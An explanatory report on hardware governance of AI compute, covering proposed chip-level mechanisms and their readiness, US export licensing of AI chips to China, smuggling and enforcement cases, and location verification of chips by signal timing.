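# Hardware governance for AI safety: the measures, how far they can be enforced, and the role of a national safety institute

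## What hardware governance covers and why chips are a point of control

Hardware governance means steering or checking the development and use of artificial intelligence (AI) through the chips and data centres it runs on. Governments already use some measures routinely. The United States controls through export licences who may buy the fastest AI chips, and the European Union places extra duties on developers that train a general-purpose model with more than a set amount of computation. Other measures are proposals or early products: checks on where a chip is after its sale, checks on what a data centre is computing, and limits that manufacturers would build into chips.

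The licensing authority is the state body that grants export licences and pursues breaches. In the United States, this is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in the Commerce Department. A safety institute is a state body that studies and tests advanced AI, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Ansari notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that the British institute tests models before release by agreement with their developers, without a statutory mandate.

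### Chips, clusters and compute

An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best-known kind is the data-centre graphics processor (GPU) that the US company Nvidia sells. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure that AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. A rule that covers only AI chips can therefore leave phones and cars unaffected. The boundary between AI chips and other chips is not exact, however, because some customers have bought gaming chips in bulk and wired them together for AI training.

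A cluster is a set of many AI chips networked so that they can work on one task. Compute is the amount of calculation that a chip, cluster or training run performs or can perform. It can refer to a total, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, single steps of arithmetic), or to a speed, measured in operations per second. A US executive order of October 2023, revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations in total, and owners to report well-networked clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, a cluster rated at 10²⁰ operations per second would perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or just under twelve days. Real clusters fall well short of their rated speed, so a real run would take longer.

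To train a model, a developer passes huge amounts of data through it and adjusts its internal numbers, the weights, until it performs well. Running the finished model to compute an output from an input is called inference. One training run takes vastly more compute than one answer, but Sastry, Heim and colleagues judge in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that inference used most of the world's AI compute by early 2024, because popular services give so many answers. The balance was different at OpenAI, a leading developer, which split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and training combined, according to the research group Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

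### The argument that compute is governable

The case for governing AI through its hardware took its current form in a paper by Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from universities, policy institutes and OpenAI. They argue first that compute matters, because models gain capabilities as developers train them with more of it. The training compute of notable models had been doubling about every six months since the early 2010s. They argue second that compute is feasible to govern, because chips are physical objects, while the other ingredients of AI (data, algorithms and finished models) are information that people can copy.

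Most product regulation deals with harmful use. The paper's case for regulating AI development as well is that trained models are easy to copy. Anyone who obtains a model's weights, by download or by theft, can run a copy on relatively few machines, and a regulator has little chance of finding every copy. Training the same model takes thousands of chips in close communication. Hardware controls are therefore strongest during training and weakest against small deployments of a model whose weights are already public.

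Sastry and colleagues argue that governing compute is feasible because of four properties. One is that compute is detectable, since a large cluster needs a building the size of several football fields, with cooling equipment, a high-capacity power connection and permits. They cite an estimate that only around 140 data centres worldwide exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023. An operator can still build underground or hide inside another industrial site, at extra cost. An analyst who finds a data centre on a satellite image also learns little about the work done there, because most large data centres hold mainly general-purpose machines.

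Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Two users also cannot use the same capacity at once. Algorithms are harder to restrict. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. The power to exclude others from a chip belongs to its holder, so a state that wants a share in that power has to act before the chip is sold, through the cloud company that rents it out, or through a function built into the chip.

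Quantifiability is the most straightforward of the four. Inspectors can count chips, and each type has measurable specifications for speed, memory and communication with other chips. A regulator has no comparable measure of a company's research talent. From the hardware, a regulator can work out the most a cluster could compute in a month, but not what it did compute. In 2024 the field still had no fully standard way of measuring the compute used in a training run.

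The last property is a concentrated supply chain. Advanced chips depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses them to produce the large majority of the world's most advanced AI chips. A government with leverage over either company has leverage over the world supply of these chips. A rival cannot appear quickly, because the lithography machines alone took several decades and billions of dollars to develop.

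Critics dispute both steps. Compute is a rough measure of danger, because a narrow model, such as one for biology, may be harmful even if it is trained with little compute. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance each year, and Sastry and colleagues concede that this makes AI somewhat harder to govern over time. The most sweeping objection in Ansari's survey comes from Mueller, who argues that AI compute is simply distributed computing and that governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best. Some evidence supports him, since start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (weights) on machines spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether that method can keep pace with the most advanced models, and the largest developers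 are, for now, becoming easier to detect. According to company figures collected by Epoch AI, OpenAI's computing fleet drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later.

It is still an open question whether governing compute is a good idea. The nineteen authors disagreed significantly about which of their own policy examples, if any, were desirable, and they warned of threats to privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and an unhealthy concentration of power.

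### Who makes AI chips and who owns them in 2026

TSMC had a record 72.5% of the world market for contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). This figure covers all types of chips, so it measures AI chip production only indirectly, though the two are closely linked. Counterpoint Research put TSMC's share at 72% in the last quarter of 2025 and named Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs among the reasons. It put Samsung second with 7%.

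There are signs of competition in the newest generation of chip manufacturing. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both brought 2-nanometre devices to market in the first quarter of 2026, while TSMC's first was not due until the third. Those devices, a laptop processor and a phone chip, show that two other companies can manufacture at that level, but they don't show that either could replace TSMC's output of AI chips.

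Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia designs the chips that provide over 60% of total AI compute, and that Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share at more than 90%, but they counted only data-centre GPUs, which excludes Google's and Amazon's own chips. The wider measure is more useful for governance, because a mechanism that only Nvidia adopted could miss more than a third of the world's AI compute.

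Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of the world total, equivalent to some 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies own just over 5%, a share that has fallen over time. This estimate excludes smuggled chips and the computing that Chinese firms rent abroad. Smuggling may be substantial, but Epoch AI thinks it unlikely to reach the millions of chips needed to close the gap.

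These are estimates based on company accounts, analysts and press reports. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* adds up different chips by converting each to H100 equivalents, based on its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic. A chip may perform worse on real work than its peak speed suggests.

The companies that use AI chips often don't own them. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. These are median estimates with wide margins of error. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave. According to Epoch AI, the five best-equipped developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. A state that wants to influence a leading developer through its hardware will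 therefore often have to deal with the company that rents it out, and much of that company's capacity will be used for other purposes.

### From factory to resale

A chip begins as a design at a company such as Nvidia. A manufacturer turns the design into silicon, and assembly and test firms finish the product. Chip companies deliver much of their hardware to server assemblers rather than to the final owner. Four or five customers bring in about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The other half comes from many smaller buyers, who are harder to track. Installing the chips in a working cluster can take weeks or months after delivery. The owner then uses the chips or rents them out, and may later sell them. Sastry and colleagues discuss a registry in which producers, sellers and resellers would all report transfers, so that chips could be tracked beyond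 the first buyer.

Ansari, a computer engineer at the University of Chester, collected the measures that researchers had proposed along this path and merged the overlapping ones into 20 mechanisms. Seven are for monitoring (finding out what people do with compute), six for verification (proving that a claim about compute is true) and seven for enforcement (preventing or punishing a breach). He rated each on a four-point scale of readiness:

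- *Currently deployable*: functional prototypes or production systems exist.
- *Near-term*: the mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research.
- *Requires R&D*: it is technically plausible but has no working prototype.
- *Speculative*: it is a concept without a clear route to construction.

The table arranges the mechanisms by the stage of a chip's life at which they act, and uses Ansari's functions and ratings. A split rating means the easier and harder versions of a mechanism differ in readiness.

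| Stage | Measure | Function | Readiness (Ansari) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Controls on chipmaking machines and factories | Enforcement | Deployable; near-term for full production controls |
| Manufacture to disposal | Chip registry; analysis of trade data | Monitoring | Near-term; trade data deployable |
| Sale | Export controls | Enforcement | Deployable |
| Installation | Limits on networking between chips | Enforcement | Near-term outside the chip; speculative inside it |
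| Installation and use | Power monitoring | Monitoring | Deployable for coarse detection; near-term for picking out AI |
| Installation and use | Physical inspection | Verification | Deployable |
| Use, rented chips | Cloud providers' billing and usage records | Monitoring | Deployable |
| Use, rented chips | Know-your-customer checks (who the customer is and who stands behind it) | Monitoring | Near-term |
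| Use, rented chips | Refusal or suspension of cloud access | Enforcement | Deployable |
| Use | Licensing or registration of large training runs | Enforcement | Deployable as reporting; requires R&D in hardware |
| Use | Workload classification (recognising training from power and network patterns) | Monitoring | Deployable with cooperative operators; near-term against evasion |
| Use | FLOP meter on the chip | Monitoring | Requires R&D |
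| Use | Attestation (a signed statement from the chip) about the workload | Verification | Requires R&D |
| Use | Cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model | Verification | Requires R&D |
| Use | Separate guarantee processor that checks the AI chip's work | Verification | Requires R&D |
| Use | Remote attestation tied to a renewable licence | Verification | Near-term on commercial features; requires R&D against states |
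| Use | Approval of a training run by several parties' digital signatures | Verification | Speculative |
| Use | Off-switches inside the chip | Enforcement | Requires R&D |
| Use and resale | Remote slowing or disabling of chips | Enforcement | Requires R&D; politically speculative |
| After sale and resale | Location verification | Monitoring | Near-term in software; requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware |

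Many of the entries under "use" are hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions in a chip, its firmware or its server that report on or restrict the chip's use. O'Gara and colleagues note that network cards and switches can also contain them, and that some need only a software update to existing equipment. If the chip's hardware has to change, its designer must add the function years before it can take effect.

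### The gap between ready measures and needed ones

Ansari's main finding is that several of the measures most important for a treaty between rivals are not ready to use. A government regulating companies on its own territory can rely on billing records, workload classification, customer checks and the power to cut off cloud access. A treaty between rivals needs measures that work without trust. For that purpose he ranks FLOP meters, proofs of training, guarantee processors and off-switches among the most important, but all four still require R&D. A treaty would also need physical inspection, which states could begin now, but it takes a lot of labour and inspectors cannot watch a site continuously.

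Ansari's ratings come from a single-author literature review, with no device tests or expert panel. He rated each mechanism by its most advanced publicly documented state and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. He acknowledges that classified or company work may be further along. The boundaries between ratings are also unclear, since he rates know-your-customer checks as near-term in one place and counts them among the currently deployable mechanisms in another. The broad division between administrative measures that exist and chip-level measures that do not is much more reliable than any single rating.

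Ansari also warns that time is limited. He cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely. Counting from April 2026, they would be in wide use between late 2031 and 2034. States have the leverage to demand such mechanisms because chipmaking is concentrated, but Ansari thinks that concentration could erode by about 2032 on a pessimistic view and 2036 on an optimistic one.

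Those end dates are scenarios, and the market figures for 2026 do not yet show the erosion; TSMC's share is at a record. The estimate of four years for a mechanism to spread may also be too long, at least when measured by share of total compute. According to Epoch AI, world computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that pace held and every new chip carried a mechanism, those chips would supply about 70% of all compute after one year and 90% after two. Anyone who wanted to avoid the mechanism could still use older chips.

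### Three kinds of evader

Whether a mechanism is secure depends on who is attacking it, and Ansari distinguishes three cases. A commercial firm that wants to avoid licence costs or reporting will mostly look for software flaws: weak firmware protection, a mistake in the licence check, or a way to disguise the workload. Known techniques, such as firmware that runs only with the maker's digital signature, can deal with most of these flaws.

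A well-resourced non-state group in a permissive country can go further and attack the chip physically. It might infer secret keys from the chip's power use, or disturb the voltage at the right instant so that a licence check fails. Both attacks can be done with commercially available tools. According to a RAND report that Ansari cites, the security features in Nvidia's H100 do not protect the GPU against physical attack. Nvidia designed them for cloud customers who share machines.

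A state has laboratories that can open a chip, probe it and rewire individual circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips one at a time would be implausibly expensive. Ansari is more worried about a state inserting a backdoor during design, packaging or manufacturing, which would put it in an entire production run.

The standard of protection a chip needs depends on who might tamper with it. Tamper-resistant hardware makes interference difficult, while tamper-evident hardware shows that it has happened, like a broken seal on a medicine bottle. Ansari argues that against firms and non-state groups, resistance only has to make cheating more expensive than complying. Against states, he would accept evidence of tampering, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors verify what countries do with nuclear material but cannot physically stop a government from cheating.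 That standard is more achievable than an unbreakable chip, but it assumes that inspectors are allowed to examine the chips afterwards. It also offers little protection against a backdoor added at the factory, because a seal fitted at the end of production would be intact. To find such a backdoor, inspectors would have to cut open sample chips and compare the circuits with the approved design.

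## Export licensing: deciding who may buy AI chips

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular product to a particular buyer abroad. The United States requires one for fast AI chips bound for certain countries or companies. A foreign owner who later ships the chip to a third country, or passes it to another company in the same country, may also need a licence. A buyer inside the United States does not need one.

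### Classification and the TPP score

An exporter begins by classifying its product, which means finding the right entry in BIS's list of controlled goods. AI chips fall under entry 3A090 if they score highly enough on total processing performance (TPP), a measure of chip speed. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

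TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the maximum number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can perform per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and neural network computation consists largely of these operations. The formula includes a 2 because datasheets count each multiply-accumulate as two operations. The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number.

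Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second. That figure already counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so the TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The strictest control starts at 4,800. With 8-bit numbers the H100 runs twice as fast, but each operation counts for half as much, so the score is the same. "Dense" means the chip carries out every multiplication. Chipmakers also advertise a doubled speed for "sparse" work, in which the chip skips some of the zeros, but that speed does not count towards TPP.

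A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The H100 has an area of about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19. Without this measure, a buyer could avoid the 4,800 threshold by ordering a larger number of small, efficient chips that each scored just below it.

| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
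| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

BIS introduced paragraphs a and b in their present form in October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023), and its newest rule, of November 2026, still refers to them. Neither paragraph covers a chip that scores below 4,800 if its maker did not design or market it for data centres. Gaming chips above that score are controlled, but exporters can ship some of them under a licence exception. Customers who wire gaming chips together for AI training may therefore still be able to buy some.

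TPP is easy to calculate from a datasheet, which makes it a practical legal test. But it describes only the peak speed of a single chip. It leaves out memory speed, which often limits how fast a chip can run a trained model, and the number of chips the customer is buying.

Classification also relies on honest information from the chip's designer. A contract manufacturer such as TSMC may not know who the real customer behind a design is. Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from a Washington think tank. BIS now tells manufacturers to presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in 3A090.a. Under the 2025 text, a manufacturer could overcome that presumption if an approved designer vouched for the chip's score, or if the manufacturer or an approved packaging firm confirmed that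 the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. (An H100 has about 80 billion.)

In November 2026 BIS narrowed these options for chips from designers it has not approved or authorised. Samsung and TSMC then halted some shipments to Chinese customers while awaiting licences, according to a Financial Times report cited in Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

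### Which destinations need a licence

Until November 2026, the written rules were much broader than what the government enforced. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the licence requirement for the fastest chips to the whole world and also covered the weights of some advanced closed models. The Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

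The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it restores the earlier licence requirement for three groups of countries, known as D:1, D:4 and D:5. Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS extended the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it saw a risk that buyers there would divert chips elsewhere. Chips for a US-based company's own operations in those five countries are exempt if the exporter reports them.

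Whether a buyer needs a licence depends on its ownership as well as its location. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a licence even if its data centre is in Europe. The November rule also extends licensing to some foreign data centres that rent computing power to such companies.

### The application and its conditions

BIS used to apply a presumption of denial to Chinese buyers, meaning that it normally refused them a licence. It changed this policy after President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, and AMD its similar MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, as JD Supra reports. The H200 has larger and faster memory than the H100 but the same processor design, so its TPP is also about 15,800.

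BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into law on 15 January 2026. For exports from the United States to China or Macau, BIS now decides case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain under the presumption of denial. To qualify for the easier review, an applicant must:

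- give the chip's specifications and the number already shipped to customers in the United States;
- show that the exports will not delay US orders or take factory capacity away from chips for US customers;
- show that exports of the chip to China and Macau will stay within half of the total computing power (measured in TPP) that US customers have received from the same model;
- confirm that the chips are not for military use or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons;
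- describe the buyer's physical security and its know-your-customer checks, and list any remote users from China and six other named countries;
- if the buyer rents out computing power, verify that it will not pass on model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission;
- have a US testing laboratory, with no financial stake in the deal, confirm the chip's specifications before shipment.

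BIS and other government departments then review the application. Most of their evidence is the applicant's own statements, some of which come from the Chinese buyer. The laboratory independently tests the chips, but only a sample of each batch and only for technical performance. Its tests can reveal that a seller is shipping a faster chip than the licence allows, but not who will use the chip a year later. BIS says that it will routinely verify the applicant's claims by "any methods it deems appropriate", so the amount of checking depends on its discretion and resources.

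### What BIS approved for China

Licensing records are normally confidential, but in November 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Brian Mast, used a power in the export control law to publish the records for AI chips. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* reports that companies had asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. BIS approved 879,868 of them, or about a quarter, according to Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*.

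The approved buyers included Tencent, with 150,000 chips, and Alibaba, with 75,000. Both are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said such companies accounted for more than 30% of the chips and questioned whether the Commerce Department had carried out a serious security review. The department replied that its January rule had added significant national security requirements, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*.

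*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the approved chips had shipped by May. In July a Commerce official told Mast's committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia has since said that it has stopped shipping H200s to China.

The approvals were large relative to China's existing computing capacity. Epoch AI's ownership estimates imply that Chinese companies held the equivalent of about a million H100s at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and rented capacity. Epoch AI counts an H200 as one H100, so delivering every approved chip would have nearly doubled that stock. Though this calculation is rough, it shows that BIS's licensing decisions can greatly affect China's computing capacity even if every buyer and seller obeys the rules.

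### End-use checks, the Entity List and prosecution

After a sale, officials can make an end-use check, a visit to see whether the goods are where they should be and the buyer is using them as promised. The case of Megaspeed International, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, shows where such a visit fits into an investigation. According to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), US authorities began investigating the company in 2024 over potential export violations and suspected it of routing restricted Nvidia chips to buyers in China.

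In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on an internal "no-sell" list. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that US and Singaporean officials also inspected a site and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive at the time. Such a visit can confirm that servers are in a building on a particular day, but it reveals much less about who uses them remotely, and the owner can move them afterwards.

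BIS can also place a company on the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence even for goods that other buyers in the same country could receive without one. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defence, Energy and Treasury departments decides on additions and does not need a criminal conviction to make one. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* reports that the committee added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. From 23 November 2026, anyone supplying them with any item under US export rules needs a licence, which BIS will normally refuse. Suppliers had 30 days to complete shipments already on their way.

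The committee cited a significant risk that the companies would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Alibaba owns one of the other firms, Apex Enterprise Solutions, and calls its listing "erroneous", according to Yeni Şafak's *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist*.

McGuire and BIS also disagree about what the listing covers. McGuire points out that BIS left out a footnote that it usually adds to extend a ban to foreign-made goods containing US technology. According to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, BIS replies that its existing rules already make it unlawful to send Megaspeed any advanced AI chip, wherever it was made. A more general weakness is that the list identifies companies by name. The people behind a listed company can set up a new one, and suppliers then have to discover the connection.

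The most serious cases go to the Justice Department. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a person who wilfully breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. The Justice Department took over the Megaspeed investigation in late 2025. In a separate case, US prosecutors brought charges in March 2026 over servers worth about $2.5 billion. If the courts uphold the charges, the case will show that evasion can reach the scale of a large company's ordinary business.

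### How many chips get past the controls

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. The best-known estimate, which the Center for a New American Security pieced together from public evidence, is that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of about 140,000. Smuggling could therefore be anything from a minor source of China's advanced computing power to one of its main sources.

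Other figures measure different things. CSIS cites analysts' estimates that more than 1 million of Nvidia's slowed-down chips have reached China through grey markets since October 2022. Nvidia designed these chips to fall within the limits in force at the time and could legally sell some of them to China for much of that period, so the figure does not measure smuggling of the most restricted chips. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* says Senator Mike Rounds's office refers to reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. No one can tell what share of the trade these known networks represent.

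The evidence establishes that large-scale smuggling happens, but not whether it is growing or shrinking, because more prosecutions could mean more smuggling or better policing. Smuggling is also only one part of China's supply. In about six months, BIS approved the export of six times as many chips as the central estimate of smuggling for all of 2024, although very few of the approved chips were delivered.

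### BIS's capacity to enforce its rules

CSIS judges that BIS lacks the staff, tools and international reach to follow chips through complex supply chains. It recommends more investigators, officers in the countries smugglers route chips through, and better software for analysing trade data. BIS's workload has also grown. It expected the H200 policy alone to add about 100 licence applications a year, each of which depends on claims about factories, customers and data centres that someone has to check. The November 2026 rule then added five countries, several of them with fast-growing data-centre industries.

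The Megaspeed case suggests that staff shortages do not fully explain slow enforcement. BIS listed the company about two years after the investigation began and 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to it. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents spent months on the case until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill that would have forced a decision on the listing within 30 days.

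Political control of the licensing authority is unsettled too. BIS (2026) said the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign that departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

Under the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, people who report violations to BIS could receive 10 to 30% of the resulting fines, which would also fund the programme. BIS would have to open a secure reporting website within 120 days and begin a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report. Employers could not punish staff for reporting. This approach fits the problem well because employees of a reseller or server company may know about false paperwork that no inspector would find. It would also give BIS more reports to investigate. The Senate has passed the bill, but the House has not.

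### The chip bills in the defence package

Congress is trying to take some of these decisions away from the executive branch through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. By October 2026 the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reports that the Senate version already contained three bills on chips.

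The first is the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would limit how freely the government can license chip sales to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an early version by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026 (Roll Call, 2026). That version would have let Congress block exports and would have banned sales of Blackwell chips to China for two years (Axios, *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee*, 2026). Lau and colleagues report that the latest version includes a permanent ban on the most advanced chips, but Eastland, reporting for Bloomberg on 4 December, describes a ban of at least 18 months.

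The MATCH Act covers the machines that make chips. The United States would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan over restrictions on sales to China. If they did not adopt similar restrictions, it would apply its own controls to their companies. An earlier draft banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, but negotiators have softened this to a requirement for US permission. The third bill, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to track exported chips.

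On 3 December the sponsors obtained consent from the last senator they needed to include all three measures in the defence bill. When Eastland reported this the next day, Congress had not yet passed the bill or published its final text, but the measures had a good chance of becoming law. The White House had helped to draft parts of the AI OVERWATCH Act but had not endorsed the package.

### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

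The main strategic objection to export controls is that they help the industry they are meant to hold back. A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from a domestic supplier such as Huawei, and its money and engineering effort then improve the domestic product. CSIS notes that Beijing has used US controls to justify large investments in the Chinese chip designers Biren and Moore Threads. It adds that foreign buyers may turn to suppliers they regard as more neutral. The Trump administration used a version of this argument to support controlled sales of the H200 to China. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said these sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

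Supporters of controls reply that a manufacturer needs advanced machines as well as demand to produce advanced chips. The United States and its allies restrict those machines too. After a classified briefing in April 2026, two committee chairmen said in a statement published by the House Intelligence Committee (2026) that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment had strengthened the US lead. They did not publish the evidence, and one of them, Mast, sponsors the AI OVERWATCH Act. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports that witnesses at a House hearing in January also doubted that China was about to overtake the United States in AI, but warned against giving China wider access to chips.

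Market evidence from 2026 suggests that Chinese production still falls well short of Chinese demand. The requests to ship 3.4 million chips in six months were equal to more than three times China's estimated stock of AI compute. Sellers may have asked for more than they expected to deliver, but such requests would make little sense if Chinese factories could supply equally good chips in the same numbers. The new rule also halted shipments from Samsung and TSMC to Chinese designers, who were therefore still relying on the two companies for some of their chips in November. Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese developer, had agreed to pay $150 million to lease Nvidia chips abroad but cancelled the contract because of the rule.

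This evidence shows a present shortage, but not how fast Chinese production would have grown without the controls. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so Chinese manufacturers are still buying foreign machines on a large scale and adding capacity. Some of that investment would have happened anyway, since China set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the broad US controls of October 2022.

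The objection is therefore most convincing against a policy that restricts chips but allows sales of chipmaking machines, because it gives Chinese manufacturers a protected market and the equipment to supply it. The objection is less convincing against joint controls on both, which is the argument for the MATCH Act. Even then, any lead that controls provide is probably temporary. CSIS points to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which built competitive models using chips bought before the controls and others obtained despite them.

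### National security and AI safety

Export controls serve national security by limiting what a rival state's companies and armed forces can compute. BIS says its January 2026 rule is meant to maintain US technological superiority. By that standard, a control succeeds if China has less computing power than it would otherwise have, or gets it later.

AI safety is a different aim, concerned with whether developers anywhere build systems that cause serious harm, through misuse or because people lose control of them. Export controls contribute to it mainly by limiting how many organisations can train the most capable models. Fewer developers are easier to monitor, and a government seeking agreement on safety standards would have fewer parties to persuade. This helps only if the remaining developers are careful, and an export licence does nothing to make them so. The five companies that own most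 of the world's AI compute are all American and need no licence to buy chips for use in the United States.

The two aims overlap little in the H200 conditions. BIS asks about US supply, military users, physical security and remote customers, but not about whether the buyer tests its models for dangerous capabilities or has a plan for containing them. The conditions closest to safety measures are the ban on use for weapons of mass destruction and the limits on transferring model weights. A government could make licences conditional on safety practices, but it would need someone able to judge those practices.

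The two aims can also conflict. The committee chairmen who defended the controls in April described an "AI Arms Race" with China. A larger lead might give American developers room to slow down when a model looks dangerous, but companies and politicians who think in terms of a race may use it to go faster. Controls also give China a reason to distrust any American proposal for monitoring chips, including one meant to verify a safety agreement binding both countries. Still, licensing has already produced records of who bought which chips and duties on sellers to know their customers. A safety regulator could use both, provided the chips are still at their recorded locations.

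## Checking where chips are after sale

A licence specifies where a chip should be, but sellers easily lose track of chips that pass through distributors and resellers. As Avellar and Grunewald explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), Nvidia and the companies that build servers around its chips are not liable when a reseller diverts the chips, unless they know the reseller intends to do so. BIS forbids exporters from deliberately avoiding such knowledge, but it is hard to prove that they did.

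Location verification means checking, after the sale, that a chip is where its licence says it is. This would make it harder to claim ignorance of a chip's location. Officials can check remotely, by timing the chip's replies to a signal, or they can send someone to look.

### How a chip's reply time limits its distance

No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers quickly must be close by. Brass and Aarne developed this idea for AI chips in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from a think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The method has to be secure against the chip's own holder, who may have a strong motive to give a false location. A check has four steps:

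1. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a random number and notes the time.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the result.
3. The server notes the time again and checks the signature, which proves that this particular chip's key produced the reply.
4. The server converts the round-trip time into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

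Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the reply in advance or reuse an old one. The conversion is simple:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If a landmark server in Singapore receives a chip's signed reply 5 milliseconds after sending a request, the signal travelled for at most 2.5 milliseconds in each direction, so the chip is within about 500 km of Singapore. It cannot be in Shenzhen, which is roughly 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre.

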